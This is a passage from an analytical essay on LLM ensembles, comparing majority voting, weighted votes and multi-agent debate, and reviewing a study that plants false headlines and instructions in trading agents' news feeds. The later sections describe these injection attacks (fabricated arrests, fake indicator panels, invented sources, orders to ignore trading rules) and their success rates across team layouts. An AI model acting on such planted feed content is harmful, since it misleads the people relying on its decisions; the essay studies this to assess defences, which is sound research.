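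Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour answers that raters preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this stage. In the larger version, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, but the correlation between copies also rose, from 0.47 to 0.75, which made the model less useful as one of several voters.

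Telling the ten copies of Llama to reason in different roles, such as sceptic, statistician or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. That is close to what a second family of models achieved. More random sampling also reduced the correlation, but at the highest setting it made the answers noticeably worse.

### When a vote beats its best member

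A panel's vote can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best one. Kohli's panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average judge but only 0.2 points more accurate than the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The Colombian vote was right on 84.3% of questions, ten points above the average model, but four models did better, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors made this panel much less accurate.

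Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

With three models, there is an exact condition for when voting pays. Let $A$ be the best model and $B$ and $C$ the others. The vote can only depart from $A$ when $B$ and $C$ both go the other way, so

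$$\text{gain over }A=P(A\text{ wrong},\,B\text{ and }C\text{ right})-P(A\text{ right},\,B\text{ and }C\text{ wrong})$$

Suppose the three models err independently, $A$ is right 80% of the time, and $B$ and $C$ are each right 70% of the time. A majority vote corrects $A$ on 9.8% of questions and wrongly overrules it on 7.2%, so the panel is 2.6 points more accurate than $A$ alone. If $A$ were right 90% of the time, the panel would be 3.2 points less accurate than $A$ alone, even though the errors are still independent. A good panel therefore needs members that are similarly accurate and fail on different questions.

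Real panels seldom meet that condition. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested all 4,060 possible panels of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The vote beat the panel's best member in 9.98% of panels. This is a harsh comparison, because an owner usually doesn't know in advance which member is best. When Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the share of panels in which the vote won rose to 18.7%.

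Designers sometimes choose panels by a diversity score, but the audit suggests that many of these scores mostly measure something other than diversity. One of them, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.991 with average inaccuracy, so a panel chosen to maximise it would consist mainly of weak models. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim found only one consistent relationship among the five scores tested: panels whose members failed together more often gained less from voting. Even this relationship was a poor predictor of which panels would beat their best member.

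Mixing models can still help when they are close in skill. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, averaged probability forecasts on 113 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They allowed five forecasts per question and tried all 101 ways of dividing them among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best division used four models. Removing xAI's Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. The researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the size of the differences.

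They explain the benefit with an old identity. If $B$ forecasters give probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_B$ with average $\bar p$, and the outcome $y$ is 1 or 0, then

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1B\sum_{b}(p_b-y)^2-\frac1B\sum_{b}(p_b-\bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which is better than the members' average but worse than the forecaster who said 80%.

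Averaging forecasts helps little when the models barely disagree. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. The models' Brier scores, which measure squared error, ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and averaging the forecasts improved on the average member's score by only 0.0047. This correlation does not measure shared error as Kohli's does, because forecasts can also agree when all of them are good.

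### Giving some votes more weight

A plain vote ignores what the panel's owner may know about the judges. Kohli tried three ways to use that knowledge. Accuracy weighting counts each judge's vote in proportion to how often the judge has been right. Dawid-Skene estimation needs no answer key. It estimates the correct labels, uses them to estimate each judge's pattern of errors, uses those patterns to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. A method borrowed from portfolio theory gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with other judges' errors.

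The table includes three other tasks. SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI on different sentences. In AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it picks the better of two answers to a request.

| Correct (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
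| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

*Results from Kohli.*

Accuracy weighting and Dawid-Skene closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Correlation weighting closed about a fifth of it on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the votes rather than in how they are counted.

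I think that is broadly right, but the test of accuracy weighting was weak. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the five least accurate judges still outweigh the four most accurate, and the weights can break a tie but not overturn a majority. Only 11 of the 1,000 items had ties. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, where nine judges choosing between two options cannot tie, the weighted and plain votes had identical scores.

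The case for cleverer counting comes from Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They prove that if models err independently once the correct answer is fixed, the best possible rule gives a model with accuracy $x$, on questions with $K$ options, the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the stronger model can outvote two of the weaker ones. These weights would not have solved the problem with Kohli's panel, because on MNLI they too could only have broken ties.

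Owners often have no answer key to calculate the models' accuracies, so Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the models agree with one another, which they call second-order information. They also propose a rule that uses agreement directly. For each answer, the rule predicts how many votes that answer would get if the other models had answered differently, then chooses the answer whose actual votes exceed the prediction by the most.

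The tests covered preference labels, general knowledge questions and predictions of which mothers would drop out of a health programme in India. With four fairly strong models, weighting votes using the models' agreement beat the plain vote on all three tasks, by 1.5, 1.1 and 0.5 points, and beat the best single model on two. It also beat the plain vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and tasks. The advantage remained when all eight available models voted, including pairs from the same family whose errors were probably correlated.

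So weighting can beat a plain vote even when the independence assumption fails, but it helps mainly on questions that split the panel. Ai and colleagues also looked at general knowledge questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The correct answer can then get at most two votes, so a plain vote can succeed only by winning a two-two tie. The plain vote was right on 17.2% of these questions and the weighted vote on 24.8%. If the plain vote settles ties at random, about a third of the questions were ties, and the weighted vote chose the correct answer in roughly seven out of ten of them. On most of the remaining questions, too many models shared the mistake for any reasonable weights to help.

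Another weakness of estimating accuracy from agreement is that models that share a mistake also agree, so their mistake counts as evidence of skill. Kohli gives this as the reason Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain vote on MNLI. Agents that all believe the same false report would look reliable for the same reason. The fake headline test with OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google models showed that such agents can come from different companies.

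Even correct weights would barely help an agent that recognises false reports when the others do not. In the earlier example of nine agents and one news feed, an ordinary agent is right 64% of the time. An agent that performs the same on sound days but recognises every false report is right 73% of the time. The formula gives its vote 1.7 times the weight of an ordinary agent's, but on a corrupted day it usually faces seven or eight agents that believed the report.

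## Debate compared with plain voting

In a debate, unlike in a plain vote, an agent that recognises a false report can tell the others why they are wrong. Tests on ordinary questions show whether agents that read one another's reasoning tend to move towards better answers, but they can't show how a team handles a false report.

Du and colleagues introduced debate among language models in 2023, with a majority vote after the last round. They reported gains over a single agent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But a debating team also produces more answers than a single agent, and pooling several answers helps even if the agents never read each other's.

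### Five answers, with and without discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured plain voting and debate separately. They ran five copies of a small open model, either Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B or Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of 100 to 300 questions. The sets covered arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. They took the plain vote from the answers the copies gave before reading one another's. In the debate condition, the copies exchanged answers for two, three or five rounds before the vote.

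The team layout also varied. In the full layout, every agent read every other agent's answer. In the sparse layout, each agent read only some of the others' answers. In the central layout, a single agent combined the answers in each round.

| Average correct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Full debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
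| Sparse debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Central debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

*Results from Choi and colleagues.*

Voting alone raised Qwen's average from 0.7205 to 0.7691, but adding any form of debate erased part or all of that gain. With three or five rounds of full debate, Qwen did slightly worse than a single agent.

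For Qwen, though, the gap between voting and debate comes from two tasks. Voting was right 99% of the time on arithmetic and 94% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 76% and 89% for two rounds of full debate. Over the other five tasks, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. For Llama, voting was still ahead on those five tasks, by 1.4 points. The safer reading is that debate added little to a vote on most tasks and clearly lowered accuracy on a few. Debate did not help three GPT-4 agents either, as voting and debate stayed within about 1.5 points of each other on four tasks.

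Part of the disagreement with earlier work may come from how researchers extract the answers. When Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting with Qwen scored 94.0% on grade-school mathematics, against 88.7% for two rounds of debate. When they used the extraction method of Du and colleagues, which misses some correct answers, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Debate gives agents more chances to write an answer that the scoring program can find, and the resulting higher score can be mistaken for better reasoning.

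The vote in this comparison also took much less computation, since each agent answered only once. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) gave both methods the same number of answers. For each of 23 open models, it compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers. Averaged over four tasks, a single agent was right 80.4% of the time, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate and the vote differed clearly only on common-sense questions, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, because agents reread one another's answers every round.

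Ferreira and colleagues' first results made debate look worse than it was. Some models wrote so much that the transcript filled the context window, so the agents returned empty answers in the last round. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before they corrected this and by 0.06 points afterwards. Anyone who runs long debates could have the same problem without noticing it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected results from nine studies. Multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate than a vote over several samples or a baseline with matched resources, and did not beat them in 74% of 474 comparisons. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about such systems, so these figures don't estimate how often debate works in general. They do show that the choice of baseline matters, since in 53 of the 123 comparisons where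 a multi-agent system beat a single answer, it did not beat a vote.

### What one round does to the agents' beliefs

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model of belief. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. An agent with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one is right 70% of the time. In each round, the agent reads the others' answers along with its own and adds 1 to an answer's tally each time that answer appears.

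Let $n$ be the agent's total tally before the round, $p$ its chance of being right, and $N$ the number of answers it reads. Its tally for the right answer is then $np$. If all the agents are identical and read everything, each answer they give is right with probability $p$, so the agent expects to add $Np$ to that tally. Its expected chance of being right after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}]=\frac{np+Np}{n+N}=p$$

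The expected value stays the same in every round, which makes the sequence a martingale. A particular debate can move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel on average.

Take three agents with tallies of 7 and 3. The table follows one round.

| Right answers among the three | How often | Each agent's new belief | Majority right in the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
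| 0 | 2.7% | 7/13 = 53.8% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8/13 = 61.5% | 67.0% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 9/13 = 69.2% | 77.4% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 10/13 = 76.9% | 86.5% |
| Average | | 70.0% | 78.0% |

*Invented numbers, for illustration.*

The average belief is still 70%, as the theorem requires. But a vote before the round would have been right 78.4% of the time, and a vote after it is right only 78.0% of the time. The theorem covers each agent's chance of being right, but the vote's accuracy also depends on how often the agents are wrong together, and they have now all updated on the same three answers. The loss is larger when agents hold their first beliefs loosely. With starting tallies of 0.7 and 0.3, each agent still has a 70% chance of being right, but the vote after one round is right only 74.5% of the time. In this model, a round of debate makes the vote less accurate because it turns some of the agents'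 independent errors into shared ones.

The model assumes that every answer counts the same, so an agent adds 1 for an answer whether the argument behind it is sound, absurd or missing. Real agents most likely break this assumption. If sound arguments persuade them more than faulty ones, beliefs will drift towards the truth and debate can beat a vote. If agents yield to confidence or fluent writing, beliefs can drift away from the truth. Using different LLMs doesn't by itself create a drift. Choi and colleagues show that the group's average belief still stays level if all agents read everything and hold their beliefs equally firmly.

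Other assumptions lead to a different result. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the question and prove conditions under which it improves on a vote. Only experiments can show which theorem's assumptions fit a given team.

The evidence for the neutral model is mixed. Choi and colleagues plotted the agents' average accuracy over five rounds and call the lines essentially flat. Most are, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The plot also seems to start after the first exchange, which would hide the largest change. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time, but the first plotted value is 54.0%. That value is unlikely to be the accuracy before talking, because five agents that were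 each right only 54% of the time could hardly have produced a vote that was right 99% of the time. A neutral process doesn't explain a drop from 81.4% to 54.0%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula that allows for drift. Let $g$ be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round and $b$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The average accuracy $p$ then changes by

$$(1-p)\,g-p\,b$$

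which is negative whenever $p$ exceeds $g/(g+b)$. Suppose a round corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones. The threshold is then 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%, because so many more of them have a right answer to lose. The formula treats $g$ and $b$ as fixed, although in practice they surely depend on how many of the others are right.

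Ferreira and colleagues found that debating agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Almost all of the benefit came in the first exchange, and a vote among nine independent answers was at least as accurate as debate.

### Voting or agreeing at the end of a discussion

A debate also needs a rule for ending. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven such rules with three agents running on Llama 3 8B. Under the three consensus rules, agents discussed a solution until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accepted it. Under the other four, they discussed for three rounds and then voted by casting one vote each, ranking the solutions, dividing points among them, or approving as many as they liked. All seven rules include discussion, so none is a plain vote in the sense used so far.

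Voting rules beat consensus rules by 13.2 percentage points on three reasoning tasks, but consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on three knowledge tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, while consensus makes agents check each fact repeatedly.

The first figure depends heavily on one task, a set of murder mysteries called MuSR. Voting led there by 26.4 points with the 8B model, which had failed to follow the instructions under the consensus rules. The 70B model did follow them, and voting then trailed by 1.3 points. With the larger model, voting's average advantage on reasoning tasks shrinks to about 4.4 points, nearly all of it from a reading comprehension test, and the advantage of consensus on knowledge tasks shrinks to 0.7 points. On the same reading test, the 8B agents did better under consensus on questions that had no answer in the text.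 Consensus may therefore suit cases in which the right response is to say that the evidence is missing.

With approval voting, 59% of the discussions on general knowledge questions ended without a decision because agents approved nearly every proposed solution. The averages for voting exclude approval voting.

Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the length of the discussion before a simple vote, from one round to ten, on questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. Accuracy trended slightly downwards with more rounds but jumped in the tenth, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that longer discussion does harm. Choi and colleagues also found lower averages after five rounds than after two, in both the full and the sparse layouts. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, average accuracy levelled off after two rounds. Longer debates are at best a poor use of money on these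 questions, and it is usually better to spend it on more agents.

### Where an exchange can add something

When every agent has read the same material, discussion adds no new facts, as in Dietrich and List's model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives this for LLM debates from the standard result in information theory that processing evidence cannot increase the information it carries. The proof applies to a perfect reader. A real model may overlook something in the text that another agent can point out, so debate can still help, but asking the model again might also help.

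Debate can help more when agents hold different evidence. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of these. A single agent that saw all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, so the task was easy with complete evidence.

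A vote among the five agents was right 7.7% of the time, and a vote over 30 answers only 1.0% of the time, as Condorcet's arithmetic predicts when most voters lean towards the same wrong option. Debate used about as many tokens as the larger vote and was right 18.2% of the time, which was still worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. All the agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the trials, so the missing evidence seldom reached the group.

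Another common argument for debate is that it can combine different models. Tillmann notes that in some papers the mix of model families was the main source of the gain. Ferreira and colleagues tested 80 teams of three different models and compared each debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents, but still scored 1.04 points below the vote (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). Five-agent teams drawn from four models roughly tied with their votes, and on general knowledge questions those with an extra copy of the weakest model beat the vote by 2.8 points. Debate was clearly ahead only in that configuration, out of many tested. All the models were open and most were small, and larger models may make better use of one another's arguments.

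Other 2026 work is more favourable to debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that a modified form of debate beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of reasoning questions. The agents start from deliberately varied answers, and each states how confident it is so that the others can weigh its answer accordingly. This departs from the neutral belief model in favour of correct answers if right agents are more confident than wrong ones. That condition may fail when inputs are false, because an agent that has read a convincing forgery has good reason to be confident in a wrong answer.

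*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average under the same budget ceiling, with its many wins mostly offset by losses. *When Debate Helps* (2026) identifies the questions on which debate can improve on voting as those where the majority has chosen a wrong answer but at least one agent has proposed the right one. In tests with two small models at matched budgets, choosing agents whose answers complement one another improved on ordinary debate.

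Voting can get some of those questions right without any discussion. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers per question from one small model and split them into 16 groups, each with one vote. A group whose answers disagreed passed much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning, while a group whose answers agreed kept most of its own. This raised accuracy on 12,032 hard multiple-choice questions from 40.7% to 42.2%. The gain is small, but the method can let a consistent minority of groups outvote an inconsistent majority, which is much of what people hope for from debate. It would fail if a false report misled every group, as weights based on agreement do.

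### Right answers that agents give up

Choi and colleagues estimated what debate loses when agents abandon right answers. In one version, an agent that had once given the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds of full debate, Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 82.9%, above the plain vote's 76.9%. This version needs the answer key, so nobody could deploy it, and it exaggerates the loss because it also locks in lucky guesses. But the result suggests that agents often give right answers during debate and later abandon them.

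They also tried two rules that need no answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached plain voting's average. Both rules make agents conform to the majority, so they help only where the majority tends to be right.

Conformity among agents also makes agreement after a discussion much weaker evidence than agreement before it. On difficult multiple-choice questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared five debating agents with five independent answers from the same model. The debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for the independent answers. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, because the debate was about as accurate as a vote that used fewer tokens (56.7% against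 58.1%).

The experiment with split evidence shows how strongly a group can keep its members from changing a wrong answer. When an agent and all four of its peers had named the same wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that choice only 4.4% of the time after reading their messages. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages with ones from unrelated questions, agents abandoned it 63.0% of the time, and the team's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 24.8%. The irrelevant text thus did less harm than the peers' actual arguments, although the team still did no better than guessing.

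Kaesberg and colleagues found a similar effect after the decision, when they showed agents the group's final answer and asked whether they agreed. Adding the transcript of the discussion reduced objections by 10% overall, and by 60% on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. A reviewer that reads the whole debate may therefore be less independent than one that sees only the proposed decision. According to Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu (2024) found that debates often converge on the majority's opinion even when it is a common misconception.

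Limiting the conversation between agents improved accuracy in tests by Kaesberg and colleagues. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before reading anyone else's. It rose by 7.4 points over ordinary discussion when the agents also could not converse and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. Both gains come from one task and one small model, but they fit the belief model, in which talking makes agents less independent.

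In the belief model, one participant that never changes its wrong answer can make debate less accurate than a plain vote. Suppose two agents each start with a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so that each is right 70% of the time, and a third gives the same wrong answer in every round. A vote without discussion is right only when both of the other agents are right, which happens 49% of the time. This falls to 42% after one round of debate and 28% after five. By the fifth round, each of the two agents' chance of being right has dropped from 70% to 53%, because the third keeps adding to their wrong tallies.

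The third agent has to be persistent to cause this decline, but not unusually persuasive. If the other agents could see that its argument was bad, they would discount its answer and the decline would slow or stop. They are less likely to notice a bad argument when it follows correctly from a false document, because the reasoning contains no mistake to find.

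## One false headline sent through three team layouts

In the belief model, one agent that keeps repeating a wrong answer makes a debate less accurate. A false headline in a shared feed is a harder case, because every agent starts from the same wrong evidence. Wang and Saxena tested this in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the study that used false reports about executives. They gave the same false items to a single trading agent and to teams with three different layouts.

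### What changed a single agent's decisions

In the main experiment, with one agent and 15 stocks, false news changed 62% of decisions. Planted instructions, such as an order to ignore the trading rules, changed only 14%, or 16% excluding those that tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have. An order to abandon the strategy conflicts with the agent's task. But the task tells the agent to use news such as a report of an arrest, so it is still following its instructions when it sells after a false report.

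The false news came in five kinds. A false fact about one concrete event, such as an arrest, changed 79% of decisions. A fake panel of price indicators changed 65%, and invented sources that all agreed changed 62%. Selective evidence, a few one-sided points presented as all that mattered, changed 53%. A vague claim that sentiment had shifted changed 51%.

The agent responded to signs of credibility such as a named authority or urgent wording. Describing the false claim as unconfirmed cut its success in changing decisions by 60% to 80%. Items naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions, so the agent did check which company a story was about, but not whether the story was true.

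Wang and Saxena put between 12 and 240 extra headlines into the feed for three stocks, and the false headline still changed the decision every time. The extra headlines were general market commentary, so none contradicted the false one. Wang and Saxena say a stronger test would add genuine reporting that contradicts it, but they have not yet run that test.

The result also depended on what the agent was about to do. The fake panel, which made a stock look attractive, changed the decision in 91% of cases where the agent would otherwise have held, but in only 12% of cases where it would have bought. Attack success rates therefore depend partly on the choice of stocks and the trading day, which matters when comparing them across experiments.

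### The team experiment

For the team experiment, Wang and Saxena tested eight stocks with one example of each kind of false news and repeated each test five times, giving 200 attacked runs per layout. Every layout received the same market data and ordinary news, and the last agent was always a trader with the same policy.

In the chain, a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, which reported to the trader. In the aggregator team, three analysts covered the company's accounts, its price indicators and market sentiment, and an aggregator combined their reports into one assessment for the trader. In the debate, three analysts wrote separate assessments and then exchanged views over two rounds. The trader read the full record of the debate, and the analysts did not vote.

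An attack succeeded if it changed the action (buy, sell or hold). A change in the number of shares alone did not count, although it had in the main experiment. Wang and Saxena first compared every layout with the single agent's benign decision, then rescored each team against its own benign decision.

| Decisions changed (%) | One agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 |
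| Vague sentiment | 38 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Selective evidence | 62 | 47 | 20 | 88 |
| Fake indicator panel | 88 | 28 | 3 | 78 |
| Invented sources that agree | 88 | 53 | 10 | 88 |
| All five kinds | 75 | 28.5 | 9.0 | 74.5 |
| All five, against own baseline | 75 | 31.0 | 9.5 | 83.5 |

*Results from Wang and Saxena. Each figure in the first five rows comes from 40 runs.*

The rescoring matters most for the debate, which made some decisions differently from the single agent even without false news. Measured against the debate's own baseline, false news changed 84% of its decisions, so the first score had slightly understated the effect. The aggregator team's score rose by half a point, or one run. This is odd because the team reportedly made the same decisions as the single agent on all eight stocks without false news, so switching baselines should not have changed its score.

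Repeated runs on one stock tend to agree, so the evidence for each layout is closer to 40 separate cases than to 200. The gap between the aggregator team and the debate is too wide to be explained by this smaller effective sample, but smaller differences between individual cells are much less certain.

### What the aggregator added

Wang and Saxena argue that the aggregator compared the false claim with the analysts' separate assessments and the real price indicators, so the trader received a hedged summary and declined to act on it. In the debate, they say, the trader acted because two rounds of discussion had made three analysts appear to agree.

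However, the three analysts were not independent sources, because they all read the same feed containing the false story, though from different viewpoints. In every run of every layout, distinctive words from that story appeared in the output of at least one agent that ran before the trader. The aggregator team changed how the trader responded to the story but did not remove it.

The false fact changed 12% of decisions in both the aggregator team and the chain, even though the chain's only analyst had no other analysts' assessments to compare with the claim. Rewriting the story may therefore have been enough to limit its effect. An analyst that summarises a story can drop the urgent wording or describe the claim as unconfirmed, and both changes had large effects on the single agent. A summary of a true story would lose the same signs of credibility.

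The aggregator team did better than the chain on the other kinds of false news. The fake panel changed 3% of the team's decisions and 28% of the chain's, while the invented sources changed 10% and 53%. One of the team's analysts specialised in price indicators and could report the real ones, which contradicted the fake panel. Comparison with visible data therefore explains the team's resistance to the fake panel more convincingly than rewriting alone.

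Caution could also explain some of the reduction. An aggregator that combines one alarming report with two ordinary ones may write a mixed assessment, and a trader that acts only when the case is clear will then hold. This can happen even if no agent considers whether the alarming report is true.

Wang and Saxena describe what the trader received in two ways. In their analysis of the teams, the trader gets a "hedged assessment instead of the raw fabricated item". In their discussion of defences, the fabricated item "reaches the trader in all three topologies". Both can be true if the story reaches the trader in a softened form. But they measured whether the story survived by checking for its words in an intermediate agent's output, which doesn't show what the trader read or how strongly the claim was worded.

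Anyone copying the design needs to know whether the trader sees the original news item or only the aggregator's summary. If it sees only the summary, the protection depends on the summary continuing to hedge. If it sees both, something else must have stopped it from acting. A simple control would use two agents, one to rewrite every news item in neutral language and one to trade on the rewritten version. If that also cut the false headline's success rate to about 10%, most of the team would be unnecessary for this protection.

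The way the false items were presented may also have helped. As a general rule, Wang and Saxena labeled the false item as adversarial when they added it to the feed, and they mention no exception for the team experiment. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini changed its action in 34% of runs with the label and 60% when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0% and 46%. These tests changed both the label and the position, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

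In a team, several agents can notice such a label and pass on a warning. The label was not enough protection on its own, because the debate did badly even with it. But the aggregator team's 9% may be too optimistic for real attacks, where nobody labels the false item.

### Why the debate did no better than one agent

Unlike in the aggregator team, the analysts in the debate read one another's views, and the trader read the whole record instead of a single assessment. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the discussion or the lack of an aggregator caused the poor result. To find out, Wang and Saxena would have needed to test a team whose three analysts reported separately to the trader, and another in which an aggregator summarised the debate.

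Some of the results fit the idea that discussion creates false agreement. Selective evidence changed 88% of the debate's decisions, compared with 62% of the single agent's. But vague sentiment changed only 20% of the debate's decisions, compared with 38% of the single agent's. The false fact changed every decision in both, so the debate could not have done worse. A more modest explanation is that the agents got no new evidence against the item from the discussion, and the trader treated three readings of one source as three opinions.

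Wang and Saxena also tested whether an attacker could exploit the debate by adding a false claim that analysts had already agreed. On six stocks, this raised the attack's success rate from 97% to 100% against the debate and from 83% to 100% against the single agent. The claim therefore worked even on an agent with no other analysts to agree with. It made little difference to the debate because the attack already succeeded there almost every time.

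The debate offered no financial protection either. When Wang and Saxena used it as the daily trader in a two-month replay of past prices, the planted news led it to make the same kind of trades as the single agent. A developer who added the debate as a safeguard would have paid for more model calls without reducing the system's exposure to planted news.

### The missing test with a true story

The aggregator team's low success rate may mean that it can tell false stories from true ones, or only that it is cautious about all of them. Wang and Saxena checked whether the team was generally reluctant to trade. With no false headline planted, it chose to trade one stock in eight, the same as the single agent. They call this a weak check that can rule out a large difference in trading but not a small one.

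A low attack success rate could come from a team that behaves normally on ordinary days but holds every stock after any dramatic news. Its decision would change only for the one stock in eight that it would otherwise have traded, so its attack success rate would be 12.5%, slightly higher than the aggregator team's 9.5%.

The real team did not follow that rule exactly. Selective evidence changed 8 of its 40 decisions. The normally traded stock could account for at most five of those changes, so at least three must have been new trades in stocks the team would otherwise have held. Still, a team could score at least as well overall by ignoring the content of striking news.

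Wang and Saxena list the aggregator team's false-positive rate as about 0%, based on eight matching decisions on ordinary news. That is too few to establish the rate firmly. A team that wrongly changed 30% of its ordinary decisions would still have about a 6% chance of changing none in eight. More ordinary days would narrow that uncertainty, but they would not show what happens when a startling report is true.

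The same teams still need to be tested on true breaking stories. Each true story should have a false counterpart that matches it in type of event, named authority and urgency. Researchers should choose events from after the models' training, so that the models cannot recognise them.

Test designers should prepare the rest of the feed as carefully as the stories. In a real market, a true report may come with a second report or a sudden fall in the price, and a fair test should let the team use that information.

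But a price fall is not always outside evidence. In the Emulex case, traders who believed the forged press release drove the price down, and an agent that checked the price a few minutes later could have taken the fall as confirmation. The test should also record how long each team takes. Wang and Saxena note that the advantage from fresh news fades within seconds to minutes, so an aggregator that eventually accepts a true story may still act too late.

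### False claims that contradict nothing

An agent can check a claim for internal consistency by reading more carefully and comparing the claim with material it already has, such as the prices in its prompt. Outside corroboration requires access to a source that the attacker does not control.

This difference explains most of GPT-4o's results in the small test of stronger models. It ignored the fake panel, which conflicted with the real indicators in its prompt. It also ignored the invented sources, but the false reports about executives changed 93% of its decisions. Even a careful reader would find no conflict between a report of an overnight arrest and the previous day's prices, because those prices would be the same whether or not the arrest had happened.

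GPT-5 fits this explanation less well. It changed its decision in 13 of the 30 runs with false reports (43%). All 13 changes involved the three stocks it already held, which it sold in about seven runs out of ten. It never acted on the reports about the two stocks it did not hold.

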